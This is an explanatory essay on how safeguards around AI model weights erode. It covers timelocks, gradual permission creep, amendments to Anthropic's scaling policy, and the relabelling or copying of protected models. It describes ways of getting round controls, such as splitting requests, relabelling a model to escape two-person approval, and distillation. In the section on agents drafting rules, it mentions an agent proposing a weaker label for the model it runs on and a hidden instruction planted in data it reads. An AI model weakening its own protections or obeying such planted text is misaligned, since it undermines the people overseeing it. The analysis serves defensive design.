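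Opponents had been alert for months. Holders had rejected two smaller versions in May and July, and OpenZeppelin had warned that one delegate suddenly controlled 325,333 COMP, more than 81% of the 400,000 needed for a valid vote. Security researchers also warned that the tokens' voting power would move with them into the vault.

The two-day timelock gave Compound time to bargain. On 29 July its head of business development, Bryan Colligan, offered a new product that would pay 30% of the project's reserves to COMP holders who locked up their tokens, if Humpy cancelled Proposal 289 that day. Otherwise, Compound would go ahead with Proposal 290, which would have taken governing power away from the delegate behind 289. Humpy cancelled, and Tally's public record of the proposal, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), lists it as cancelled.

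Whether this counts as stopping an attack depends on one's view of the vote. Humpy's group had bought its tokens on the open market and won under the existing rules, and it presented the vault as a way for holders to earn a return. But the proposal would have given the people who asked for it control of a large block of votes. Compound had no guardian, so it had to make a concession to get the proposal withdrawn. Plans for a later governor, also published on Tally, include a Proposal Guardian whom the token holders appoint.

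Indexed Finance, another token-governed project, came closer to disaster. In November 2023 its users narrowly outvoted one hostile proposal, but a second attacker then bought more tokens than they could match. Their only remaining defence was a proposal, filed a day earlier, that would have permanently locked everyone out of the project's assets. It was due to take effect first, and the attacker had bought in too late to vote on it. The attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues say the project escaped both attacks through luck and unorthodox proposals.

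### Exit windows and security councils

An exit window is a delay that lets users withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets minimum exit windows for Ethereum's rollups.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exit window | At least 7 days for upgrades that start outside the security council | At least 30 days for unwanted upgrades, even if token holders voted for them |
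| Security council | At least 8 members, with 75% needed to act | May act only on errors that software detects on the blockchain |
| Immediate upgrades | Council may make them | Only to fix those detected errors |

L2BEAT's conditions for a rating require council members to disclose their names or pseudonyms, and count several accounts that belong to one organisation as a single member. Most networks don't meet these conditions. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, cites a 2025 study in which 86% of 129 such networks allowed instant upgrades with no exit window.

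L2BEAT also requires a separate challenge period, during which anyone can dispute a false claim about a network's funds. In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum for Stage 1 from seven days to five. One day gives an honest challenger time to outbid an attacker paying to keep the challenge off the blockchain. The other four allow for network failures, and are eight times the 12-hour upper bound that Buterin had suggested based on Ethereum's worst past incidents. Stage 2 keeps seven days because Ethereum's users might need about six to detect a takeover by a majority of its operators and organise a response. L2BEAT chose each figure by estimating how long defenders would need, and an AI developer could set its delay the same way.

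### How long should the wait be?

Suppose three reviewers each look at the fictional developer's queue at random times, on average once in five days. The chance that at least one of them looks during a wait of *T* days is

1 − e^(−3*T*/5).

This gives about 70% for two days and 98.5% for seven. However, a reviewer may look at a change without recognising the harm, and one who spots a problem needs time to check it and find whoever can stop the change. The table adds these complications separately, with one column assuming that stopping a change takes a day and the other that a reviewer recognises the harm in only 30% of looks.

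| Wait | Someone looks | Someone looks with a day to spare | Someone looks and recognises the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 45% | 0% | 16% |
| 2 days | 70% | 45% | 30% |
| 7 days | 98.5% | 97% | 72% |

The last column is probably too optimistic for the longer waits, because it is calculated as if each look were an independent chance to spot a problem. A reviewer who misunderstood the change on Monday may well misunderstand it again on Friday. The Tornado Cash voters might have read their proposal many times without noticing the extra function.

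The developer can improve coverage with the same amount of work by spacing out the checks. If three reviewers each check the queue once every five days, taking turns at even intervals, someone checks it every 40 hours, so a two-day wait always includes at least one check. Automatic notices would bring reviewers to the queue sooner.

The developer should count the delay in working days, because a change that enters a two-day queue on Friday evening would otherwise take effect on Sunday evening, when perhaps nobody has looked at it. The clock should also stop if the notice or veto system breaks down. L2BEAT raises a related concern about networks that a small group can pause, since a pause might use up the exit window while users are unable to leave.

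### Staff cannot withdraw

A Compound lender who dislikes a queued change can withdraw their money without anyone's agreement. Employees of an AI developer can object or resign, but the model's weights stay where they are, under the new rule. The delay protects the weights only if someone can veto the change and the people who proposed it can't remove that person before the delay ends.

If any one reviewer can veto any change, one stubborn or compromised reviewer can block everything. Buterin suggests a milder power for rollups, letting any single council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks so that the others have time to act. At the fictional developer, one reviewer could add a week to the wait, and a veto could require two of the three reviewers. An unsure reviewer would be more willing to ask for another week than to reject a colleague's change. Each reviewer should be able to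 extend the wait only once per change, or repeated extensions would amount to a veto.

The developer also has to test the veto. From April to August 2021, a fault in Tally caused votes against proposals to count as votes in favour, and voters did not notice because the site did not show the details in a readable form. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that this significantly influenced any result. At an AI developer, a similar fault might go unnoticed until a change that someone thought they had vetoed took effect.

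### Changes that cannot wait

Changes that tighten access should take effect immediately, as they do under asymmetric approval. *Legitimate Overrides* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compiles 705 thefts and other exploits on blockchains and 137 attempts to intervene. Small groups of authorised signers contained an incident in a median of about 30 minutes and security councils in about 90 minutes, but votes by token holders took days. The small groups may have been faster partly because they dealt with simpler incidents, but votes are too slow to stop a theft in progress.

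The power to tighten access immediately also needs limits. L2BEAT allows a small group to pause a network only if the pause expires and the group must then wait before pausing again. If one administrator at the fictional developer froze all reads of the weights, the freeze could lapse after a day unless a second person extended it. If nobody could extend the freeze, an attacker could wait for it to end.

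Urgent fixes that loosen a rule are harder to provide for. Beanstalk's attacker used the emergency route, which was meant to let the project respond quickly. Moonwell, a lending service, has a 24-hour timelock and a "Break Glass Guardian", an emergency account that can bypass the timelock and return control to the legitimate governance system. In March 2026, an attacker spent about $1,800 on a vote that put some $1 million at risk. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* described the guardian as one of two ways to stop the proposal, along with outvoting the attacker. The guardian needs two of three signatures, according to CryptoRank, so anyone who gained control of two signers could also bypass the delay.

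The fictional developer could make its exception much narrower by letting two on-call engineers skip the wait only to restore a version of the policy that reviewers had approved and marked as safe to return to. The mark matters because an old version may contain a loose rule that someone has since fixed. The exception would also need the expiry and alerts recommended earlier for emergency access. A new permission required in an emergency would still have to go through the queue, so the developer would have to decide in advance whether it could tolerate an outage that long.

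### Delays in ordinary products

Many common products already have delays like these. If a customer asks Amazon's key management service to delete an encryption key, the key stops working at once, but Amazon waits seven to 30 days before permanently destroying it, and the customer can cancel during that time. When an iPhone is away from its usual locations, Apple's Stolen Device Protection makes anyone trying to change the account password wait an hour and then pass a second face or fingerprint check.

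GitHub's deployment settings come closer to what the fictional developer needs. They include a timer that can hold an approved change for up to 30 days before software applies it. But by default a repository's administrators can bypass the timer, so a developer that relied on it would have to turn that option off and control who could turn it back on.

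## Can a series of small approved changes remove a restriction?

A series of small approved changes can remove a restriction if reviewers compare each change only with the previous version. Several changes that each loosen the rules slightly can add up to one that the same reviewers would have refused. This is called erosion. Tools that detect drift, meaning unapproved edits, miss erosion because every change was approved.

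### From 12 custodians to 36

Suppose a new research project at the fictional developer needs two people who can approve reads of the weights, and the administrators add them to the custodian group. A month later, another project makes the same request. After twelve such requests the group has grown from 12 members to 36. Each request had a good reason and the proper approval, but nobody removed the people whose projects had ended.

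The rule still requires two custodians, but 630 pairs can now approve a read, up from 66. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting into any one account, as before, the chance of getting into at least two rises from 0.6% to 5%.

| Custodians | Pairs who can approve a read | Chance that a thief controls two or more | Rise since the previous change (points) | Rise since the start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
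| 12 | 66 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 14 | 91 | 0.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 120 | 1.1% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 153 | 1.4% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 190 | 1.7% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 28 | 378 | 3.2% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 36 | 630 | 5.0% | 0.5 | 4.4 |

No single change adds more than half a percentage point. The later requests may even look more modest than the early ones, since going from 12 custodians to 14 enlarges the group by 17% and going from 34 to 36 enlarges it by only 6%. If the developer gave extra scrutiny to any change that added a full point, a single request for 24 new custodians would get it, but the twelve small requests would not. Someone who expected a large request to be refused could deliberately split it.

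Small changes to several rules can also combine to weaken a restriction. One change might extend an approved read from an hour to a day, another from a day to a month, and a third might let custodians approve a whole team instead of one person. Two approvals would then give a team access for a month. The invariant that nobody can read the weights without approval from two custodians would still hold, and a solver would still prove it.

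### Excess permissions in organisations

In 2022 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of more than 680,000 users, roles and other identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at over 200 organisations. Unit 42 counted a permission as excessive if it had gone unused for 60 days, and by that measure 99% of the identities had too much access.

The measure is harsh, because a custodian who approves one emergency read a year would count as having too much access. Palo Alto Networks also sells tools that find such permissions. More importantly, the study looked at accounts at a single point in time, so it can't separate permissions that built up gradually from those that were too broad from the start. Unit 42 found that cloud providers' ready-made policies granted about 2.5 times as many permissions as the policies customers wrote themselves, which suggests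 that much of the excess was there from the start.

The RubyGems dispute is a small example of developers keeping rights they no longer needed. All but one of those in the last round of removals had been inactive for years or had never contributed. There is good evidence that organisations leave unneeded permissions in place, but much less about how quickly those permissions build up.

### The normalisation of deviance

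The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). From 1981, engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol found that hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but the engineers studied it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each level of damage they accepted became part of the standard for judging the next. In January 1986 a seal failed on a cold morning, and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

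Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Most people followed NASA's procedures, and each decision seemed reasonable in light of the earlier ones. The administrators who added 24 custodians were in a similar position.

The analogy has limits. Vaughan studied a single disaster in detail, which can't show how often teams accept small deviations without harm. The loosening of an access policy should also be easier to notice, because anyone can count custodians, while NASA's engineers had to estimate a physical risk from scattered data. But the engineers could inspect the seals after each flight, whereas a theft from a developer may go undiscovered. A dishonest insider can also ask for the limits on their own access to be relaxed, a risk that has no counterpart in the case of the seals.

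### Amendments to Anthropic's scaling policy

AI developers don't publish the history of their live access rules, so outsiders can't check whether those rules have eroded. The closest public record is the series of amendments to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. An amendment changes what Anthropic has promised to protect against, but it doesn't give anyone access to the model weights.

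Anthropic lists the versions on its website with a short summary of most changes. The grouping of changes below into loosening and tightening is not Anthropic's.

| Version | Loosened | Tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments of models every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; outside experts consulted |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | New threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes |
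| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Nothing listed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unconditional promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and a public safety roadmap |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Narrower definition of the AI research threshold | Nothing of substance |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing listed | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
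| 3.3, May 2026 | Direction unclear: new definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Direction unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed again; complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Some changes strengthen one safeguard while weakening another. Giving the complete Risk Report to fewer employees protects secrets better, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

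In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised controls against only "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

The new wording of the phrase drops "highly" and adds "or". Under the old wording, a custodian at the fictional developer would have fallen outside the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and under a state's control. Under the new wording, all 12 custodians fall outside it, because they are sophisticated insiders by Anthropic's definition.

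Anthropic called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote". It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to help make weapons, and that a universal jailbreak (a way to get past a model's refusals on almost any subject) was more likely than theft to cause this. On this argument, the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. This is plausible if an employee sells the weights to one buyer, but less so if the employee posts them online, because anyone could then run the model without safeguards.

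Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the timing. About a week after the change, Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections. Greenblatt thought the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

Anthropic had recently failed to meet two of the rules that version 2.0 loosened. Its review of the policy's first year found that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the deadline to six months. In one area, the evaluations had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, and the new policy replaced that margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them, and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Both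 reasons may be right, but relaxing a standard after missing it is also how Vaughan's process works. One difference is that Anthropic published the fact that it had missed these rules.

Before the February 2026 rewrite, Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says of its recommended safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, and its own are weaker. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

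Critics see this as the loss of the policy's most important restriction. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published on thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists the rewrite among his reasons to doubt the company, because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a list of costly decisions that included delaying a model and supporting export controls. GovAI, which researches AI governance, worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other developers will weaken their own commitments, but also sees value in a company being honest about its constraints.

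Anthropic's main reason is the argument against pausing unilaterally, described earlier. A personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company could always revise the policy, even if readers thought it was "binding ourselves to the mast". The old text supports this, since a footnote in versions 2.0 and 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The current policy applies the same reasoning in advance.

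**The AI research threshold** is meant to show when AI is greatly speeding up AI progress, and two changes made it harder to cross. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, it added that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools had made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic described the April change as mostly a clarification and said in July that the threshold had proved hard to define.

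*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article partly written by a bot, quotes a November 2026 stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. This is some evidence that Anthropic was not redefining the threshold to avoid ever reaching it. The timing is still open to question, because five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

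The amendments are only partly a case of erosion. The largest loosening came in one announced rewrite that people could debate as a whole. The insider footnote is a better example, because Anthropic presented it as minor and the exclusion was still in force in August 2026. The published standard became weaker, but this doesn't show that the rules in use did. Some of Anthropic's actual controls, such as its two-person rule, may have become stricter.

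### Comparing with a fixed baseline

The simplest remedy for erosion is to compare every change with a fixed earlier version as well as the previous one. If the fictional developer required extra review of any request once the chance of theft had risen by at least one percentage point since the start, the fourth request, at 20 custodians, would trigger it.

Anthropic uses both kinds of comparison. In version 3.4, it promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" for its ASL-3 protections. This sets a fixed minimum, so loosening a measure once does not lower the minimum for the next change. But the minimum is based on the protections Anthropic activated in May 2025, after it had excluded more insiders from the standard, so it keeps that loosening in place.

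Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe how its practices have changed since the previous report. Under the policy, Anthropic should also try to ensure that lasting changes don't "significantly increase the level of risk". If Anthropic counted a 10% increase as insignificant and accepted one with every report, the risk would more than double after eight reports, which would take two to four years.

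The website has a similar limitation. As of May 2026, it offered marked-up comparisons for four versions, each against the one before, so readers had to compare the full texts to see everything that had changed since 2023. Anthropic handles its roadmap better. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially modified, so readers can, for example, compare a testing goal set in February 2026 with the result that Anthropic reported in October.

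A baseline becomes less useful as the company changes. After a few years, a comparison might list hundreds of differences that people approved for good reasons, and reviewers would stop reading it. Comparing what the rules allow instead of how they are worded makes the list shorter. The developer could report how many people can read the weights without anyone else's approval, how many pairs of people can approve a read and how long an approval lasts.

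### Caps, expiry dates and starting from zero

A cap limits the total loosening, however many steps it takes. Suppose the fictional developer lets administrators add custodians only while the number of pairs stays below twice the original 66. The first two requests would pass, bringing the total to 120 pairs. The third would bring it to 153 and need approval from an outsider. Because removing a custodian frees up room under the cap, administrators would have a reason to remove people who no longer need the role. But a cap on pairs wouldn't prevent an approval from lasting a month instead of an hour, so the developer would need a separate limit on duration.

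Expiry dates remove permissions that nobody remembers to withdraw. If two new custodians join each month and each addition lapses after three months, the group levels off at 18 members instead of reaching 36, and the chance of theft stays at about 1.4%. This assumes that people don't renew the additions automatically. Only changes that loosen a rule should expire, because when a tightening change expires, the looser rule comes back.

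Under periodic re-approval from zero, the list of custodians starts empty at each review, and a person goes back on it only if someone explains why they need the role. In an ordinary access review, the reviewer removes names from the existing list, so a busy reviewer who does nothing leaves everyone in place. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people involved in access reviews for *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014) and found that the number of permissions, the frequency of reviews and the many exceptions made the work difficult. Reviewing 36 custodians from zero is manageable, but reviewing every permission at a large company this way probably is not. The developer should review the custodians in groups, because a late review of the whole list could leave nobody able to approve a read.

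Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards to be "revisited and re-approved at least annually". Under version 3.4, the regular check is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. This is closer to a fresh assessment than a list of changes would be, although it may not be if the report reuses most of the previous one's reasoning.

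### Who may reset the baseline

Every one of these remedies depends on a starting point, a limit or a date that someone can change. There can be good reasons to change the baseline, for example if the company has tripled in size and needs more custodians. But if the administrators who approve new custodians can also reset the baseline, they can clear the alarm each time it sounds. With an alarm at one point above the baseline, they would have to reset the baseline at 20, 26 and 32 custodians to reach 36. That is still better than no alarm, since someone would have three chances to ask why the group keeps growing.

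The developer should therefore require approval from someone outside the group that makes routine changes, such as the person who must approve loosening the rule on the strongest model. It should also keep the original baseline after a reset and show comparisons with both the original and new baselines, so that the total change since the beginning stays visible.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the same two people also decided whether the company had met the required safeguards. Whoever judges compliance has an interest in a standard that is easy to meet, so the board's independence is important.

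Anthropic has slightly loosened its rule for giving notice of amendments. In version 2.2, it promised to update the public policy "before any changes take effect". In version 3.4, it promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so the public may not see a change until the day it takes effect.

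## Can a model lose its protection by being relabelled?

Relabelling a model can remove its protection in a single step, without any change to the rules. Access rules usually apply to a class of assets, and an asset's label determines its class, so whoever changes the label changes which rule applies.

### The strongest model becomes a research checkpoint

Suppose the fictional developer writes its rules by label:

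```
allow read on label "frontier"             if approvals >= 2
allow read on label "research-checkpoint"  if requester is in researchers
```

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, and researchers load many of them to see how training is going. The labels are kept in a registry, a database with one entry for each model. One afternoon somebody edits the entry for the strongest model:

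```
model:  atlas
label:  frontier  ->  research-checkpoint
```

Until then, a read needed approval from two of the 12 custodians. Now any of the company's 150 researchers can read the weights without anyone else's approval. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting into any one account, as before, the chance of reaching the weights by an ordinary read rises from 0.6% to 78%.

Relabelling `atlas` changes neither the policy file nor the live rules, so a program that compares them would find no difference. A solver would still prove that every read of a "frontier" model needs two approvals, but the proof would no longer cover `atlas`. The log would show a researcher reading a checkpoint, which is routine.

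Suppose eight engineers run the registry and all belong to the research group. Each can relabel the model and then read it without anyone else's agreement, so the number of people who can act alone rises from seven to 15. The right to edit labels is therefore also a right to change permissions. The same is true in Amazon's cloud, where a policy can grant access according to tags, short labels that customers attach to files and servers.

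A model may also lose its protection by accident. If a script labels every new entry "research-checkpoint" and an engineer copies `atlas` for an experiment, the copy starts with the weaker label. It would be safer to give new entries the strictest label until somebody lowers it.

### Ninety edits to a trade agreement

Lee and Lee, at the Korea Trade Network, tested the effect of changing a label in a dataspace, where companies share data under agreements that software enforces. Their example is a certificate of origin, which states where goods were made. Its ten fields fall into three classes: public facts such as the country of origin, commercial quantities such as weight, and the identities of the companies involved.

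The agreement lets a customer's AI agent read the public facts and most of the quantities for customs clearance. It also requires software to remove the identities before the agent sees the data. The agent can pass work to a sub-agent, which may read only public facts.

If someone moves the consignee, the company receiving the goods, from the identity class to the public class, both agents can then read its name. The software still removes the other two identities, so the protection appears to be working.

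Lee and Lee fixed their design and wrote their software before generating any edits. They made 90 separate edits and checked 344,512 possible requests before and after each one. The requests covered every combination of seven requesters, eight purposes and 6,152 choices of action and fields. Of the 90 edits, 84 changed the text of the agreement, for example by adding a permission or deleting a duty, and 69 of those affected what the software allowed or required. The other six only moved an identity field to a lower class, and all six changed what the agents could read. Moving a field to the public class allowed 80 requests that the software had refused, and moving it to the middle class allowed 64.

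They also compared two automatic checks that pick out edits for closer review. One looks only at changes to the agreement's text, and the other also flags every change of label. Each check had a literal version, in which "removes a prohibition" means deleting it, and a broad version, in which the phrase includes any weakening.

| Check | Missed, of 69 text edits with an effect | Missed, of 6 label edits | Flagged, of 15 edits with no effect |
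|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, read literally | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Text only, read broadly | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Text and labels, read literally | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| Text and labels, read broadly | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The results for label edits were certain in advance, because one check ignores labels and the other flags every change to them. The important finding is that every label change altered access in this setting. The 33 misses are also a warning to anyone writing such a check, because nearly half of the effective text edits passed a literal reading of sensible conditions.

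Lee and Lee designed the edits to be harmful, so the experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. They applied each edit alone to one starting agreement and used their own model of the rules instead of live dataspace software. One of them wrote the edit generator, the evaluator and the checks. They counted an edit as flagged if the software sent it to a reviewer, and did not test whether a reviewer would have refused it. They point out that lowering a field's class looks to a reviewer like correcting a mistake. The results are for trade documents, but the mechanism would also work at an AI developer because it requires only rules that refer to labels.

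### Agents may draft rules but not publish them

Lee and Lee hold that an AI agent is "a subject of the governance plane and never an author of it". By an author they mean whoever makes a rule binding, so an agent can still draft agreements and propose labels. In their design, a person approves the draft, and the approval produces a single-use credential tied to that exact version. The publishing system requires this credential, and agents cannot reach the service that issues it.

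This stops an agent from publishing a rule, but not from writing a bad draft that a tired person approves. An attacker could influence the draft through the data the agent reads, for instance by hiding an instruction in a database column's name. At an AI developer, an agent asked to tidy the registry might propose a weaker label for the model it runs on. The principle would allow this, but a person would have to approve the change.

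Having a person review every label change takes time. On an earlier set of 380 drafts, checking labels and other sensitive content as well as text raised the share needing human review from 37% to 71%, but most of those drafts were simulated attacks. Lee and Lee estimate that if 99% of drafts were harmless and 2% of the harmless ones changed a label, the share needing review would rise from 0.5% to 2.8%. A central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating companies, depending mainly on how often they submitted drafts. Lee and Lee propose letting each company review its own drafts and send only changes to labels, shared vocabulary and the checking software to the central team, but they have not measured how common such changes are.

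The burden should be much lighter for the fictional developer, which might relabel a few important models a year. The developer should have a reviewer check label changes in both directions, because raising a label can also grant access. For example, under the two rules above, an engineer outside the research group can't read a checkpoint at all, but could read it with two approvals if somebody raised its label to "frontier".

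### Tranquility and declassification

Military computer security has treated relabelling as dangerous since the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the US research organisation MITRE, described a system in which every user and every file has a security level, such as "secret". If L(*x*) is the level of *x*, two rules apply:

- A user *s* may read a file *f* only if L(*s*) ≥ L(*f*).
- A user *s* may write to a file *f* only if L(*f*) ≥ L(*s*).

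The rule about writing stops someone from reading a secret file and copying its contents into an unclassified one. Neither rule covers how the levels are set or changed. The computer scientist John McLean showed in the 1980s why this matters by imagining System Z, which answers any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest level and then granting access. Every user and file is then at the same level, so System Z obeys both rules, yet everyone can read everything.

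Bell and LaPadula's model rules this out by assuming tranquility, which Lee and Lee summarise as nobody changing a label while it is in use. Later textbooks distinguish strong tranquility, under which labels never change while the system runs, from weak tranquility, under which they may change only in ways that don't violate the security policy. Lowering a label is then a separate act, called declassification, that only certain people may perform. The US government's Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, specifies which officials can declassify information. It also requires anyone who copies or summarises classified material to carry its markings forward.

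Strong tranquility would be too strict for an AI developer because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has tested it, and old models may eventually need less protection. Weak tranquility fits better, with strict control over any change that lets someone new read the weights. The control catalogue that Thiergart and colleagues build on mentions "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" for reassigning labels.

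### Who decides that a model is covered?

The draft SL5 standard applies its strictest controls to "covered models", which are frontier models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection". The company therefore decides both what the label means and which models receive it.

Thiergart and colleagues would keep systems with direct access to a covered model in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network where only tested and signed code may run. Staff could not write and run code interactively there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would slow any theft. Their draft also bases staff vetting partly on access to covered models. If the company decided that a model was not covered, it could move the model out of the enclave and let less thoroughly vetted people handle it. Researchers who find the enclave slow to work in would have a reason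 to want that decision.

The company knows its models best, and an outside body could hardly test every checkpoint. But the company also pays for the protection. Anthropic similarly decides for itself whether its models have reached the AI research threshold in its scaling policy, a threshold it has narrowed twice. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that third parties decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough.

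California's SB 53 instead defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies can't dispute that measurement as easily as a judgement about capability, but it is a crude guide to danger, because a model trained with less computing power may still be very capable.

What triggers a rule also matters. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) said that developers should publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, whenever they release a covered model. A developer that never released its strongest model would not have to publish one under this rule. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears more powerful than Anthropic's top Mythos model and that the company does not plan to release. The public learned about it from Anthropic's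 regular risk report, which the same proposal would also require. An access rule that listed models by product name would miss Model 2 unless someone added it.

### Copies of a protected model

Developers constantly make new models from old ones. If each new file needs a fresh decision about its label, a protected model can lose its protection through ordinary work.

| Copy | Relation to the original | Sensible starting label |
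|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | The same weights, slightly changed | Same as the original |
| Compressed | The same model in a smaller file, usually a little less accurate | Same as the original |
| Partly trained | An earlier state, from which someone could finish the training | The label expected for the finished model |
| Distilled | New weights, trained on the original's answers | Same as the original until tests show that it is much less capable |

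A fine-tuned copy may be more dangerous than the original if it has lost its refusals. SB 53 addresses this by adding the computing power used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. Compression makes a model easier to steal. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 shrinks a two-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, which a thief copying one gigabyte a second could take in about eight minutes instead of 33.

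Distillation is the hardest case because the new model contains none of the original weights. Anthropic worries that outsiders could distil its models' abilities into near-frontier systems without safeguards. According to rud.is, the company tested its defences by training other models on transcripts of its own model's answers. The defences clearly reduced those models' improvement in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. This suggests a distilled model can inherit some of the abilities the label is meant to protect, though the size of the effect isn't public. Thiergart and colleagues include outputs that could be used for distillation among the assets a developer must protect. A distilled model might fall below SB 53's threshold, because training one can take far less computing power.

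### One set of weights under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which its system card calls "two configurations" of the same new model. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes the safeguards as settings applied when the model runs, separate from the weights.

| Configuration | Users | Safeguards |
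|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The general public | Requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5 | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| Planned biology programme | Selected researchers | Biology and chemistry safeguards lifted, cybersecurity safeguards kept |
| Some safety evaluations | Testers | Cybersecurity safeguards deliberately switched off |

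The names don't match the safeguards exactly. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the biology version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

This arrangement lets most people use a very capable model while dangerous requests go elsewhere. Anthropic says its safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But the safeguards protect only the service, and a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. The files therefore need the same protection whichever product they serve. If a developer's storage rules were looser for products on general release, the same weights would be less protected under that label.

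The developer therefore needs one label for the weights, to set who may read or copy them, and another for each configuration, to set who may use it. Someone who can move a customer's account from one configuration to another has the right to edit permissions, even without access to any file. At the fictional developer, people who manage customer accounts might hold that right without being on a list of administrators.

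A rule that covers a class of models is harder to avoid by relabelling than a rule that names a product. Anthropic now requires customers' traffic to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. This requirement covers "Mythos-class models", including future ones with similar or greater abilities, so renaming a model would not by itself exempt it. However, Anthropic still judges which models belong to the class.

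### Labels that follow the weights

Software can pass labels on automatically. Under Bell and LaPadula's rule about writing, a job that has read "frontier" weights could save files only in storage with the "frontier" label. Every fine-tuned or compressed copy would then inherit the label.

The drawback is that everything else the job saves inherits the label, including logs, test scores and charts. If researchers needed two approvals to look at a chart, they would ask for declassification every day, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests. The developer could let a small trusted program export up to one megabyte from each job without approval. That is enough for scores and charts, but copying a two-terabyte model this way would take two million jobs.

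Distillation gets around this kind of tracking because the model's answers leave through ordinary use. The developer couldn't practically label every answer, but it could label any large collection of them. According to rud.is, Anthropic looks for roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, along with a real gain in ability, when judging whether a distillation attack has succeeded. The fictional developer could use a similar figure to decide when a training set needs protection.

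A simpler defence is a list of checksums for all "frontier" files. The storage system would require two approvals for any file on the list, regardless of its label in the registry. This would have stopped the edit to `atlas`. However, a fine-tuned or compressed copy would not match the list, so the list can only supplement inherited labels.

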